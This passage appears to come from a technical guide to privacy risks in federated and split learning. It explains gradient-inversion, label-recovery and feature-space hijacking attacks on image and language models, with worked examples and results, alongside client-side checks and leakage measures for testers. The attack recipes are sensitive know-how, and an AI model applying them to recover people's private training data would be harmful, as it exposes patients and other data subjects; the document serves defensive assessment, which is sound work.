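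*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes a procedure called peeling that separates many of the mixed examples. Suppose a batch has two records, $x_1 = (2, 1)$ and $x_2 = (1, 3)$. Neuron 1 fires only for $x_1$, with sensitivity 0.5. Neuron 2 fires for both, with sensitivity 0.2 for $x_1$ and 0.4 for $x_2$. The server receives a weight gradient of $(1, 0.5)$ and a bias gradient of 0.5 for neuron 1, and $(0.8, 1.4)$ and 0.6 for neuron 2.

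1. Neuron 1 gives $(1, 0.5)/0.5 = (2, 1)$, which is $x_1$.
2. Neuron 2 gives $(0.8, 1.4)/0.6 \approx (1.33, 2.33)$, which is a mix.
3. The server subtracts $x_1$'s contribution to neuron 2. That is $0.2 \times (2, 1) = (0.4, 0.2)$ from the weight gradient and 0.2 from the bias gradient, which leaves $(0.4, 1.2)$ and 0.4.
4. The division now gives $(0.4, 1.2)/0.4 = (1, 3)$, which is $x_2$.

The server can calculate the 0.2 in step 3, which the client never sent as a separate number, because it has both $x_1$ and the model. It tries each possible label and calculates the sensitivity of every neuron to $x_1$. The right label gives 0.5 at neuron 1, matching the bias gradient the client sent, and 0.2 at neuron 2. This check also exposes the mixes. Since $(1.33, 2.33)$ isn't a real record, it's very unlikely that any label would reproduce the 0.6 at neuron 2, so the server can avoid subtracting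 this mix.

Earlier attacks of this kind could recover only the examples that some neuron isolates. A neuron fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate an example only if a flat cut separates that example from the rest. These examples are the corners of the batch's convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains the batch. If four patients form a square on a plot of age against blood pressure and a fifth is in the middle, no straight line separates the fifth from the other four. Peeling overcomes this limit by removing outer patients, which makes the middle one a corner.

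Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons in the first layer and random initial weights. The server followed the protocol and saw one gradient. The table gives the average share of the batch the server recovered.

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
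| CIFAR-10 photographs | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS (smartphone motion records) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST digits | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The recovery of 94 to 100% of ImageNet batches of up to 128 images therefore doesn't extend to every dataset. But the images counted as recovered are exact copies with the correct labels, which gradient matching hardly ever achieves. The experiments used 64-bit arithmetic. At the lower precision common in training, rounding errors could build up as the server subtracts one example after another.

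The attack recovers unusual examples first. In one batch of 256 images, it recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 images in successive rounds, 61 in total, and then stopped. The early ones looked unusual, such as very dark photographs. In a hospital, the patients with the most unusual records might be the most likely to have their data exposed.

### Modern image models mostly resist gradient matching

Valadi and colleagues reached a much more reassuring result for image models, even though they made the attack easy. Clients sent the gradient of a single image, the server had the label, and dropout was off. The researchers tested five well-known classifiers on ImageNet photographs at the usual 224 by 224 pixels. Only one, Swin-T, leaked recognizable structure, and adding a second image to the batch reduced its reconstruction to near noise.

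They also ran what they believe are the first such attacks on object detectors, which find and label several objects in a picture. All three detectors resisted when clients trained in the ordinary way, but YOLOv8-nano leaked a faint but visible image when its normalisation layers ran in inference mode. People don't normally train YOLOv8 this way. In training mode, batch normalisation uses the current input's own mean and variance, which makes the gradient depend on the private image in a more complicated way. In inference mode, it uses stored averages instead, so it only multiplies and shifts.

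To check that their attack wasn't simply weak, Valadi and colleagues improved it using the normalisation statistics that clients often send with their weights. With common settings, the new running mean is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the current batch's mean. The server knows the old value because it sent it, so it can compute

$$\mu_{\text{batch}} = 10\,\mu_{\text{new}} - 9\,\mu_{\text{old}}.$$

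If a running mean moves from 2.0 to 2.1, the batch mean was 3.0. Using these exact batch statistics raised the SSIM from 0.030 to 0.054 on a "pre-activation" ResNet-18, which normalises before each convolution instead of after it. Both scores are very low, but the reconstructions kept some recognizable content, and Valadi and colleagues judged success partly by eye. The ordinary ResNet-18 resisted reconstruction in training mode.

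### A cheaper check than the full attack

A failed search might mean that the gradient doesn't identify the image, or only that the search got stuck. Valadi and colleagues' feasibility probe helps to tell these apart. It needs the true image $x^*$, so only a tester can use it. The tester starts from a noise image $x_0$ and moves in a straight line to the true one:

$$x(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,x_0 + \alpha\,x^*, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

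At regular points along the line, the tester measures how much a small step towards the true image improves the gradient match, and compares this with the improvement from each of ten random steps of the same length. The score $\nu$ is the share of cases in which the best random step does better, averaged over ten noise images and most of the line. If $\nu$ is near 1, the objective gives a search almost no guidance towards the true image. The probe takes about 4,000 forward and backward passes. A single attack takes about 10,000 iterations, each requiring more computation than one of those passes, and tuning its settings raises the total to about 100,000 iterations.

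| Detector | $\nu$, training mode | $\nu$, inference mode | Image recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-nano | 0.97 | 0.00 | Faintly, in inference mode only |
| RetinaNet | 0.88 | 0.68 | No |
| DETR | 0.91 | 0.91 | No |

The probe is better at ruling out an attack than at predicting that one will succeed. On small CIFAR-10 images, ViT-B/16 scored 0.09 and ConvNeXt-T scored 0.01, yet the full attack failed on both. At 224 by 224 pixels, every model scored 0, including those that resisted the attack, because the random steps were too weak a baseline. An attack on YOLOv8-nano in inference mode, run in 32-bit arithmetic, failed only because of rounding, since the objective changed by only about 10⁻¹⁰ along the whole line.

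### Why the two results are compatible

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered 121 of 128 ImageNet photographs, while another group could barely recover one. The results differ because Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi fed the raw pixels into a fully connected layer, while most image models begin with a convolution. A convolutional filter applies the same weights at thousands of positions, and its gradient sums the contributions from all of them. A single photograph therefore acts like a batch of thousands of small patches, and dividing the two gradients returns a mix of the patches. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi left convolutional first layers to future work.

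A larger image makes matching harder, because matching has to search over every pixel at once. Exact recovery avoids this difficulty because each neuron's weight gradient has one entry for every pixel value.

The remaining difference is the use of priors, which exact recovery doesn't need but gradient matching depends on heavily. Valadi and colleagues deliberately left out priors learned from large image collections. GradViT (2022) used one, taken from a pretrained network, and reported reconstructing 224 by 224 images from vision transformers. The resistance Valadi and colleagues found therefore applies to gradient matching without a learned prior. They tested only one target image per setting, and they warn that small networks on low-resolution medical images resemble the models that leaked. A Swedish hospital project prompted the study, but that project used tabular data, which the experiments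 don't cover.

### Several local steps

So far the client has sent the gradient of one batch, as in FedSGD. Guo and colleagues also tested gradient matching on CIFAR-100 with FedAvg, where an update combines many local steps. When the server treated the update as a single gradient, the PSNR was between 10.5 and 11.6 dB, no better than a plain grey rectangle, which scores roughly 12 dB on images like these. When the server used the client's settings to simulate the client's training, the PSNR rose to between 11.5 and 15.2 dB and the SSIM reached 0.53, so some outlines may have survived.

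Local steps also interfere with peeling, because an example's sensitivity changes at every step and the server can't calculate it without the intermediate weights. But the simple division can still work. Suppose the client uses plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, and $x$ is the only example that activates a certain neuron during the local steps. If $c_t$ is the sensitivity at step $t$, the neuron's weights change by $-\eta \sum_t c_t x$ and its bias by $-\eta \sum_t c_t$, so dividing the weight change by the bias change still gives $x$. A tester can compute this ratio for every neuron in a fully connected first layer within seconds and compare the results with the client's data.

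### Text models

A language model's attention layers contain linear steps, and the gradients for those steps give away text for much the same reason as the unencrypted gradients gave away heartbeats. Let $Z$ hold the vectors for all $T$ tokens in the batch, one per row, each with $d$ numbers. One of the linear steps computes "queries" $Q = ZW_Q$, and the gradient for its weights is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_Q} = Z^\top \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial Q}.$$

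Every column of this matrix is a weighted sum of the token vectors. If $T$ is smaller than $d$, the columns normally span the same $T$-dimensional space as the token vectors. With two tokens and $d = 3$, for example, that space is a plane. An attack called DAGER tests which tokens in the vocabulary have vectors lying in the space.

Exact tests like this fail when the gradient contains small errors. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) instead adjust a guessed vector until it is as close as possible to the space at several layers, then choose the nearest token. They attacked Gemma-3-4B, an open language model from Google, using 16-token passages and gradients with varying amounts of noise. The scores are ROUGE-1, which measures token overlap regardless of order on a scale from 0 to 100.

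| Passages in the batch | Attack | No noise | $\sigma = 0.00001$ | $\sigma = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DAGER | 93.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | TIGER | 98.8 | 97.4 | 71.1 |
| 8 | DAGER | 85.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | TIGER | 92.2 | 83.9 | 19.4 |

A score of 19.4 could come largely from common words. Still, the model's accuracy on a set of test questions hardly changed until the noise exceeded 0.01, so a client could add the amounts of noise in the table, lose almost no accuracy and yet leak text. Storing the gradients in a 16-bit format reduced TIGER's score for batches of four only from 99.1 to 94.5, but reduced DAGER's to zero.

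Both attacks lose their signal as the number of tokens approaches $d$. In the smallest GPT-2, $d$ is 768, so a batch of eight 128-token passages is too large. Kalikman and colleagues gave their attacker the passage lengths but not the gradient of the embedding table. A client that also sends that gradient may directly reveal which words it used, as in the word-counting model that McMahan and colleagues described.

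### Fine-tuning a small added module

Many clients now fine-tune only a small addition to a large model. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the original weight matrix $W$ stays fixed, and the client trains two thin matrices whose product is added to $W$. The number of columns in the first matrix, called the rank, might be 16. The client sends far fewer numbers, and the gradient can span at most as many dimensions as the rank, which hinders subspace attacks on text. DAGER therefore works only if the batch has no more tokens than the rank.

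Images are less well protected. Guo and colleagues attacked vision transformers with LoRA by adjusting a generator's weights. They reconstructed small images fairly well but failed on full-size ImageNet photographs. Elsewhere in the paper, they say this method works only on networks with sigmoid activations, but vision transformers don't normally use those, so the restriction can't be general.

Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking the Privacy Promise* that the server can recover much of the lost detail by choosing the model's architecture. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and adds a position vector to each. With LoRA these vectors usually stay fixed, so the gradient contains little information about where each patch belongs, and the reconstructed patches are jumbled. Badiya and colleagues had the server prescribe trainable position vectors in every block.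 For a single CIFAR-10 image, this raised the PSNR of a generator-based attack from 15.8 to 25.9 dB and the SSIM from 0.34 to 0.79. Lowering the LoRA rank to 16 didn't prevent the improvement.

For batches of four, the PSNR rose from 12.1 to 21.0 dB, but the gain was much smaller for batches of 16 or more. With several local steps on 16 images, the PSNR reached only 13.1 to 13.6 dB, barely above that of a grey rectangle. The attacker also needs a generator trained on similar images. Badiya and colleagues call their server honest but curious because it announces the extra parameters and because those parameters improve the model. A client who accepts an architecture on the server's recommendation may see little difference between this and tampering.

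### A server that changes the model

A malicious server can set up the first layer so that its neurons isolate individual records. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives every first-layer neuron the same weights but a different bias, so the neurons' parallel boundaries cut the space of possible records into slices. If one neuron fires for five records and its neighbour fires for the same five and one more, subtracting their rescaled gradients leaves only the sixth.

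The server can't tell at once whether a slice holds one record or several, so in the next round it cuts the slice again and randomly changes the last layer, which changes every record's sensitivity. If the slice holds one record, its vector keeps the same direction, but if it holds several, their mix changes and so does the direction. The attack recovered all 2,048 records of a census-based income dataset within 11 rounds and produced no false ones. An earlier attack needed 20 rounds. After four rounds, it had produced nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, and the attacker couldn't tell which were false.

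The attack assumes that the client computes one gradient on the same full dataset in every round. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's version needs only one round. They use a similar batch of data to choose biases that make the right number of examples activate each neuron. With this change, they recovered whole batches of 512 smartphone motion records, while the honest server had recovered less than half of a batch of 128.

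A convolutional first layer does not protect inputs if the server can insert another layer in front of it. Guo and colleagues used the Robbing the Fed attack to insert a layer in front of ResNet-18, and recovered 61 of 64 ImageNet photographs from a single batch. A variant of the attack also works with FedAvg.

Guo and colleagues consider malicious attacks impractical because clients can detect them. Some are easy to spot because they use a layer with a thousand identical sets of weights, which training doesn't produce. Unusual biases on ordinary random weights would be much harder to notice. Clients can detect either kind only if their software inspects each model before training it, and Diana and colleagues assume it doesn't.

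### Sorting a system into high or low concern

The checks below assume that the server sees each client's update separately and without added noise. Secure aggregation or differential privacy can justify less concern, but only after the protected messages have been tested.

1. **Does the client check the model it receives?** If it runs whatever the server sends, concern is high for any architecture unless the server is trusted not to tamper.
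2. **Does each update cover a single step, with a fully connected ReLU layer on the raw input?** Concern is high for batches of up to about 128 with 1,000 neurons. Run peeling, and test larger batches too, since some examples still leak.
3. **Is it a text model that sends single-step gradients?** Concern is high if the batch has fewer tokens than the hidden dimension, or no more than the rank if the client uses LoRA. Run TIGER or a similar attack that tolerates noise.
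4. **Is it an image model with small images or batches of one to four?** Treat concern as high until gradient matching has failed, both with and without a generator. Look especially for normalisation in inference mode, pre-activation networks and trainable position vectors in every block.
5. **Does none of these apply?** Concern about reconstruction is low if the client also takes many local steps over many examples. Compute the simple ratio anyway if the first layer is fully connected.

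For example, a clinic that trains a small fully connected network on 60 patient records and sends one gradient per round belongs in the high group, even if the server is honest. A factory that trains a standard object detector on thousands of photographs, takes hundreds of local steps per round, and checks each model against a signed copy belongs in the low group.

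## Check the gradients exchanged at the cut: leaked labels and hijacked training

A split model also exchanges gradients, but with respect to activations instead of weights. A federated update sums over a whole batch, so an attacker has to separate the examples. At the cut, each example has its own row in the gradient, and that row depends on the example's label, so whoever receives the gradient may be able to infer the labels. And because the client trains its layers with the gradient the server returns, a malicious server can decide what those layers learn.

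### Why the gradient depends on the label

Take a model with two classes, 0 and 1, in which the party with the labels runs a single linear layer. It computes a score $s = w \cdot z + b$ from the activation $z$ and turns it into $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, the probability of class 1. The usual loss is $-\log p$ if the label $y$ is 1 and $-\log(1-p)$ if it is 0. One expression covers the derivative in both cases:

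$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s} = p - y, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} = (p-y)\,w.$$

Since $p$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, $p - y$ is negative for every example of class 1 and positive for every example of class 0. The gradients for the two classes therefore point in opposite directions. An attacker can sort the examples into two groups without knowing $w$, then use one example with a known label to identify which group is which.

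When one class is rare, the length of the gradient can be enough to reveal the label. Suppose an advertising company holds data about the people who click on an advert, and a shop knows which of them bought something. If one click in ten leads to a purchase, an untrained model soon learns to predict about 0.1 for everyone. A buyer's gradient then has length $0.9\lVert w \rVert$ and a non-buyer's has length $0.1\lVert w \rVert$. In *ExPLoit*, Kariyappa and Qureshi describe an earlier attack that labels every gradient above some length a purchase. It worked very well on a real set of advertising records, but they chose the cut-off using the true labels, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Always answering "no purchase" on those records was already right about 90% of the time.

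In this example, the attacker is the party with the inputs, as can happen in vertical federated learning. In a U-shaped split, the client has the labels and the server receives the gradient, but the calculation is the same.

### Recovering labels with ExPLoit

If the label holder runs several layers, $w$ becomes $\partial s/\partial z$, which differs between examples, and the gradients no longer lie on one line. ExPLoit deals with this by replaying the training:

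1. During normal training, the attacker saves each activation $z_i$ and the gradient $g_i$ that comes back.
2. It builds a stand-in for the label holder's layers, with random weights, and gives every example an adjustable trial label $y_i'$, which is a set of class probabilities.
3. It runs the saved activations through the stand-in and computes the gradients $g_i'$ that the trial labels would have produced. It then adjusts the labels and the stand-in together to minimize

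$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_i' - g_i \rVert_2 \;+\; \lambda_1 \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[H(y_i', p_i')]}{H(P)} \;+\; \lambda_2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, P').$$

The second term is the cross-entropy between the trial labels and the stand-in's predictions $p_i'$, scaled by the entropy of the class frequencies $P$. It is small only when each trial label and the matching prediction both put most of their probability on the same class. The third term keeps the frequencies of the trial labels, $P'$, close to $P$. The attacker must know or guess $P$, for example from published figures on a disease's prevalence.

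An attacker can also infer labels from the activations alone. Training a classifier tends to bring activations of the same class together, so a standard clustering algorithm can group them without any labels. Another attack, model completion, uses a few labelled examples to train new final layers on the activations. Neither attack needs gradients, so both still work after training ends.

Kariyappa and Qureshi compared the attacks after ten passes over the data, with two fully connected layers on the label holder's side. They gave the model completion attack four labelled examples per class.

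| Dataset | Classes | Random guess | Model completion | ExPLoit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 10 | 10% | 75.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10% | 61.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1% | 15.3% | 94.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 0.5% | 6.9% | 80.6% |

ExPLoit's figures measure how well it groups examples by class. When all classes are equally common, the attacker still needs one known example of each class to match each group to its label.

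The attack did worse early in training, when the label holder's layers were changing quickly, and recovered only 30.7% of CIFAR-100 labels from the first pass. Its accuracy also fell to 65.7% on the tenth pass when the label holder ran more layers of a different kind from the stand-in's. Kariyappa and Qureshi point out that an attacker could try several designs for the stand-in and keep the one that fits best, so a label holder shouldn't rely on that drop. Without the class-frequency term, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 60.8%.

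They also tried clipping the gradients and adding noise. On FashionMNIST, this reduced label recovery by 51.8% and test accuracy by only 2.3%. On CIFAR-10, it reduced label recovery by 79% but also lowered test accuracy by 38%.

One possible defence against the attacks that use activations is to add a penalty modelled on potential energy. It makes activations of the same class repel each other like electric charges of the same sign, which should push them towards the boundaries between classes. The label holder can learn those boundaries from many labelled examples, but an attacker with only a handful may not find them. Clustering should also work less well on groups that are spread out. But calculating the penalty requires the labels, so its gradient depends on them too, and a label holder who uses this defence still has to test ExPLoit separately.

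### Feature-space hijacking

Passive attacks such as SDAR train a copy of the client's layers. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, reversed this, so that the client's layers learn to copy the server's. Their feature-space hijacking attack goes as follows:

1. The server trains an encoder and a decoder on public images. The encoder turns an image into a code of the same size as the client's activation, and the decoder turns the code back into the image.
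2. It trains a discriminator $D$ to tell the encoder's codes from the client's activations. An output near 1 means "from the encoder".
3. It replaces the real training loss with $\log(1 - D(f_c(x)))$, which is low when $D$ mistakes the client's activation for one of the encoder's codes. It sends the client the gradient of this loss.
4. The client updates its layers as usual. After many rounds its activations look like the encoder's codes, and the server's decoder can turn them into images.

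The discriminator only pushes the client to produce plausible codes. It doesn't directly force the client's code for an image to match the encoder's code for the same image, but in the experiments the two matched closely enough for accurate reconstructions.

The server can carry out this attack without labels or any knowledge of the task or the client's layers. Pasquini and colleagues reconstructed handwritten digits and clothing accurately within about 1,000 rounds, and celebrity portraits within about 3,000. Moving the cut deeper slowed the attack but barely changed the final error at the four depths they tested. A deep cut that defeats a passive attack may therefore offer little protection against a malicious server.

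The public images didn't have to match the private ones closely. Faces from a different collection worked almost as well as faces from the same collection as the private images, and a server that had never seen a particular digit could usually still reconstruct it. The server could also replace the decoder with a classifier and infer a person's gender with over 90% accuracy, in fewer rounds than a full reconstruction took.

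A U-shaped split doesn't prevent this. The server can send arbitrary numbers to the client's last layers, ignore the gradient that comes back, and return a forged gradient to the client's first layers. The client could at least see that its loss wasn't falling, whereas in a plain split it relies on the server to report the loss. But a more careful server could train real middle layers on the hijacked activations, since an activation that contains the whole image also contains enough information to classify it.

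### How clients can detect hijacking

The client can also use the link between gradients and labels to check the server. An honest server's gradients depend on the labels, while the forged gradients come from a loss that doesn't use them.

*SplitGuard* (2021) tests for hijacking by having the client occasionally send batches with false labels. An honest server returns gradients for these batches that differ noticeably in size and direction from the others, while the gradients from a server that is hijacking the training look much the same for both. The client doesn't update its own layers on the false batches, but an honest server can't recognize them, so it updates its layers on them, which slightly harms the model.

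*SplitGuard* acknowledged that a server might notice the false labels, but considered this unlikely. In 2023, Fu, Ma and colleagues showed in *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose* that a server can detect them. Their attack, SplitSpy, trains an honest model alongside the malicious one, uses it to spot examples whose labels look wrong, and returns honest gradients for those examples. SplitGuard's scores for SplitSpy were in the same range as for honest training.

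Fu and colleagues then proposed Gradients Scrutinizer, a check that doesn't require the client to plant anything the server could find. The client uses cosine similarity to compare pairs of gradients within each batch. With an honest server, gradients should be more alike for two examples with the same label than for two with different labels. In the two-class model above, the similarity is 1 for a pair with the same label and −1 for a pair with different labels. The client combines the average gap between the two sets of similarities with how much the sets overlap and how smoothly their averages change from round to round. Smoothness is useful because training against a discriminator tends to be unstable.

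The client starts scoring at round 50 and decides after ten scores. The check detected the original attack at round 59 on all four image datasets tested. By then, the server's reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images had an SSIM of about 0.09, compared with 0.70 if the attack continued. The check also detected SplitSpy and four attacks designed to evade it by making the forged gradients depend on labels in various ways. One of these four attacks gave honest gradients a weight of 80%.

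These results are encouraging but don't guarantee detection. Forged gradients can still show a gap between labels, because they depend on the image, and two pictures of trucks usually look more alike than a truck and a frog. Fu and colleagues offer a proof that there is no gap, but it relies on the forged loss containing no label and overlooks this dependence on the image. They also set the threshold on FashionMNIST knowing all their attacks, including the ones designed to evade the check, so a new kind of attack might evade it more successfully. Detection was less reliable with batches of 16 and with an uneven version of the MNIST digits.

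*SplitOut* (2023), another passive approach, uses the local outlier factor, a standard algorithm that flags data points in unusually sparse surroundings, to distinguish a hijacker's gradients from an honest server's. It reported almost perfect accuracy, assuming the client has a modest amount of spare computing power.

A server passes all of these checks if it returns the correct gradients, as it does in the SDAR and FORA attacks.

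### What a U-shaped split still gives away

A U-shaped split keeps the labels on the client, but the server needs a gradient to train its middle layers. For a language model, that gradient can give away the text. Suppose the client's last segment is only the output layer, with a weight matrix $W$ that has one row $w_v$ for each token $v$. If the server's output at one position is $h$ and the next token is $y$, the gradient for that position is

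$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h} = W^\top p - w_y.$$

The server already has $h$. If it also has the public version of $W$, it can estimate $p$ and $W^\top p$, subtract the gradient, and look for the token whose row is closest to the result. (If the loss is an average over $N$ tokens, it first multiplies the gradient by $N$, which it can work out from the padding information it receives.)

When the client keeps more layers, the server can search for the labels instead. *Gradient Mirage* describes an attack that adjusts a trial label sequence until its gradient matches the one the server received. This is easier than gradient inversion in federated learning, because the server already has the activations and only has to find the labels.

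The gradient at the first cut contains similar information. In the GPT-2 experiment described earlier, *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* reports that an attack using only this gradient recovered 24% of tokens when the cut was after the third layer and 50% when it was after the sixth. Combining the gradient with the activations after the sixth layer raised recovery from 94.20% to 97.38%. Adding noise as large as the gradient lowered this only to 96.83%.

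No gradients flow once training ends, but the model's answers can still leak. Gu and colleagues studied this in June 2026 with a client that ran the first four and last four layers of a fine-tuned language model. The server knew the public versions of those layers and followed the protocol. It had two sources of information about the response:

- It can feed its own output into the public last layers and read off the predicted tokens. This works because fine-tuning usually changes those layers only slightly.
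- The model writes one token at a time, and the client passes each new token back through its first layers to get the next one. The server therefore receives activations for the whole response except the last token, just as it does for the prompt.

Their attack, PIDI, first guesses the response using the public last layers, and guesses the prompt using a small network trained on 50 examples. It then refines both guesses by searching for embeddings that reproduce the activations. It processes long texts 50 tokens at a time, then runs a final search over the whole text. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B in BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for overlapping word sequences.

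| Type of question | Prompt, PIDI | Response, PIDI | Response, public last layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.873 | 0.893 | 0.836 |
| Medicine | 0.931 | 0.831 | 0.522 |
| General | 0.953 | 0.916 | 0.783 |

Keeping more layers on the client protected the prompt better than the response. With Llama-3.2-3B on the finance questions, increasing the client's layers from three to six at each end lowered the prompt score from 0.954 to 0.623, but the response score only from 0.946 to 0.828.

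Gu and colleagues also propose a defence, ADMI, which limits the information in the first activations and trains the client's last layers to differ from the public ones. It reduced PIDI's scores to almost zero in most tests, but PIDI isn't always the best attack on a defended system. With Qwen2.5-7B on general questions, ADMI lowered PIDI's response score from 0.975 to 0.489, while a simpler attack using only the public last layers still scored 0.757, compared with 0.807 without a defence. PIDI's search had probably made a good first guess worse. ADMI did stop the simpler attack in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset. A tester should score prompts and responses separately, and run both attacks.

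### What to verify in each round

A client can run these checks during training and use only public data for the first 60 rounds, so that a hijacker caught in those rounds receives no private data.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare returned gradients for same-label and different-label pairs | A server that trains the client's layers for another purpose | Tampering when batches are small; tasks without repeated classes |
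| In a U-shaped split, measure the loss on held-out examples | A server that ignores the agreed task | A server that trains the real task alongside the attack |
| Before sending a gradient, test whether its rows reveal labels or decoys | Leaks such as the all-zero decoy rows described earlier | Attacks the client didn't try |
| Refuse unexpected changes to batch size or the number of rounds | A server that prolongs training or changes the batches to suit an attack | A server that can work within the agreed settings |

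Acting on the third check can raise the loss very little. In the system with decoys, Politis and Pappas hid the zero rows by clipping each row of the gradient and adding noise to it, which raised the held-out loss by only about 0.01.

The first check is harder to apply to language models, where the label at each position is one of tens of thousands of tokens and most labels in a batch appear only once or twice. Fu and colleagues tested it only on images.

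The client can't verify what the server does with a message. The server may store it, train a decoder on it, or run it through the public last layers, and none of this changes what the server sends back. A label holder has the same problem with ExPLoit, which runs entirely on data saved from honest training. Checking the traffic can't rule out these attacks, so the client has to test its messages against them before sending any private data.

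## Measure leakage and bound what an attacker could recover

Since a better attack may succeed where others have failed, a tester also needs measures that don't depend on running an attack. Statistical measures describe how the message depends on the private input, and some come with a proof that no attacker can recover the input with less than a certain error. The most important condition for these proofs is that the client adds noise to the message, which it usually doesn't do in ordinary split learning.

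### What the usual scores miss

Attacks are scored on how closely they reconstruct the input, and proofs set limits on that score. Mean squared error compares two images pixel by pixel. If an attacker recovers an X-ray perfectly but shifted by a few pixels, the error can be large even though a doctor could read the image just as well. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches, on a scale from −1 to 1. *Privacy Partitioning* (2018) described it as highly consistent with human perception.

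Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, found much weaker agreement. They attacked 14 image classifiers through their gradients and had five people judge each reconstruction. They ranked the classifiers from leakiest to safest, once by the human judgements and once by each score. SSIM's rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.29, so the two agreed on the order of about 65% of pairs of classifiers, compared with 50% by chance. LPIPS, which compares images by their features in a pretrained network, reached 0.40, or 70% of pairs. An image classifier's accuracy on the reconstructions matched the human ranking more closely, with a correlation of 0.70 for a good classifier and 0.50 for a weaker one.

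But the people in that comparison were naming the kind of object in the picture. A server that runs the rest of a classifier learns this anyway, so being able to recognize a truck isn't always a leak that matters. A tester should ask people about the secret itself, such as whether two pictures show the same patient.

For text, *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) defines token accuracy as the share of positions with the right token. If the attacker misses the first word and recovers all the others in order, each one is a place out, and the accuracy can be zero. Token F1 avoids this by ignoring positions. With $P$ for the share of recovered tokens that are correct and $R$ for the share of original tokens recovered,

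$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If a note reads "patient has no cancer" and the attacker recovers "patient has cancer", counting each word as a token gives a $P$ of 1, an $R$ of 0.75 and an $F_1$ of 0.86, although the meaning is reversed. An attacker who recovers only a name and a diagnosis from a long letter gets an $F_1$ close to zero, so recovered names and diagnoses need to be counted separately.

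### Subtracting the baseline

If the attacker's accuracy on an attribute is $a$ and the best guess without the message is right with probability $b$, a fairer score is

$$\frac{a-b}{1-b},$$

the share of the possible improvement that the attacker achieved. In the earlier pacemaker example, an accuracy of 97% scores 0. The 68.8% that Fu and colleagues reached on private conditions, against 25% for guessing, scores 58%. For an error $E$ and a baseline error $E_0$, the equivalent is $1 - E/E_0$. At the deepest cut in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, where a grey rectangle has an error of 0.064, SDAR scores 67%, PCAT 11% and UnSplit slightly below zero.

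The baseline should include anything the server will obtain regardless. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, averaged all the MNIST training images of each digit. The average 7, 1 or 0 looks much like any individual one, so a server that has only the label, which is 3.3 bits of information, can already produce a good likeness. They conclude that no client can prevent reconstructions of this quality while still letting the server classify digits accurately, and that a paper claiming otherwise probably used a weak attack. Averaging fails on CIFAR-10 because images of cats, for example, vary too much for their average to resemble any particular one.

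An average over all records can also hide a serious leak. The peeling attack exactly recovered 61 of the 256 images in one batch and none of the others. If a tester reported only the mean error, that result would look mediocre.

### A worked example with one private number

Suppose the private input is a single number $x$, such as a patient's blood pressure on a standardized scale. The client sends $z = 2x + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1. Fisher information measures how strongly the distribution of $z$ responds to a small change in $x$:

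$$I(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\log p(z \mid x)\right)^2\right].$$

Here $\log p(z \mid x)$ is $-(z-2x)^2/2$ plus a constant. Its derivative with respect to $x$ is $2(z-2x) = 2\varepsilon$. The Fisher information is the mean of the squared derivative, $4\varepsilon^2$, so it equals 4.

The Cramér–Rao bound applies to unbiased estimates, meaning guesses that average out to the true $x$ whatever $x$ is. Their variance is at least $1/I(x)$, which is 0.25 here. The guess $z/2 = x + \varepsilon/2$ has exactly that variance.

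An attacker who knows something about patients can do better. Suppose $x$ comes from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Large values are rare, so when $z/2$ is large, noise has probably inflated it, and the attacker should move the guess towards zero. The best guess is $0.4z$. Its error is

$$0.4(2x+\varepsilon) - x = -0.2x + 0.4\varepsilon,$$

and the mean square of that is $0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20$. This is below the Cramér–Rao limit, but the bound doesn't apply, since the guess is biased. For a patient with $x = 3$, it averages 2.4.

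The van Trees inequality covers attackers of this kind. It adds the Fisher information of the prior, $J$, to that of the message:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{x}-x)^2\big] \ge \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[I(x)] + J}.$$

A standard normal prior has $J = 1$, so the limit is $1/(4+1) = 0.20$, which the attacker reaches. This limit applies to the error averaged over patients, so the error for a particular patient can be lower. For a patient with $x = 0$, the attacker's mean squared error is 0.16.

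Mutual information, the amount $z$ reveals about $x$, is $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1+4) \approx 1.16$ bits. The table shows the effect of changing the noise or the attacker's prior.

| What the attacker knows about $x$ | Noise $\sigma$ | Best error without $z$ | Best error with $z$ | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.16 bits |
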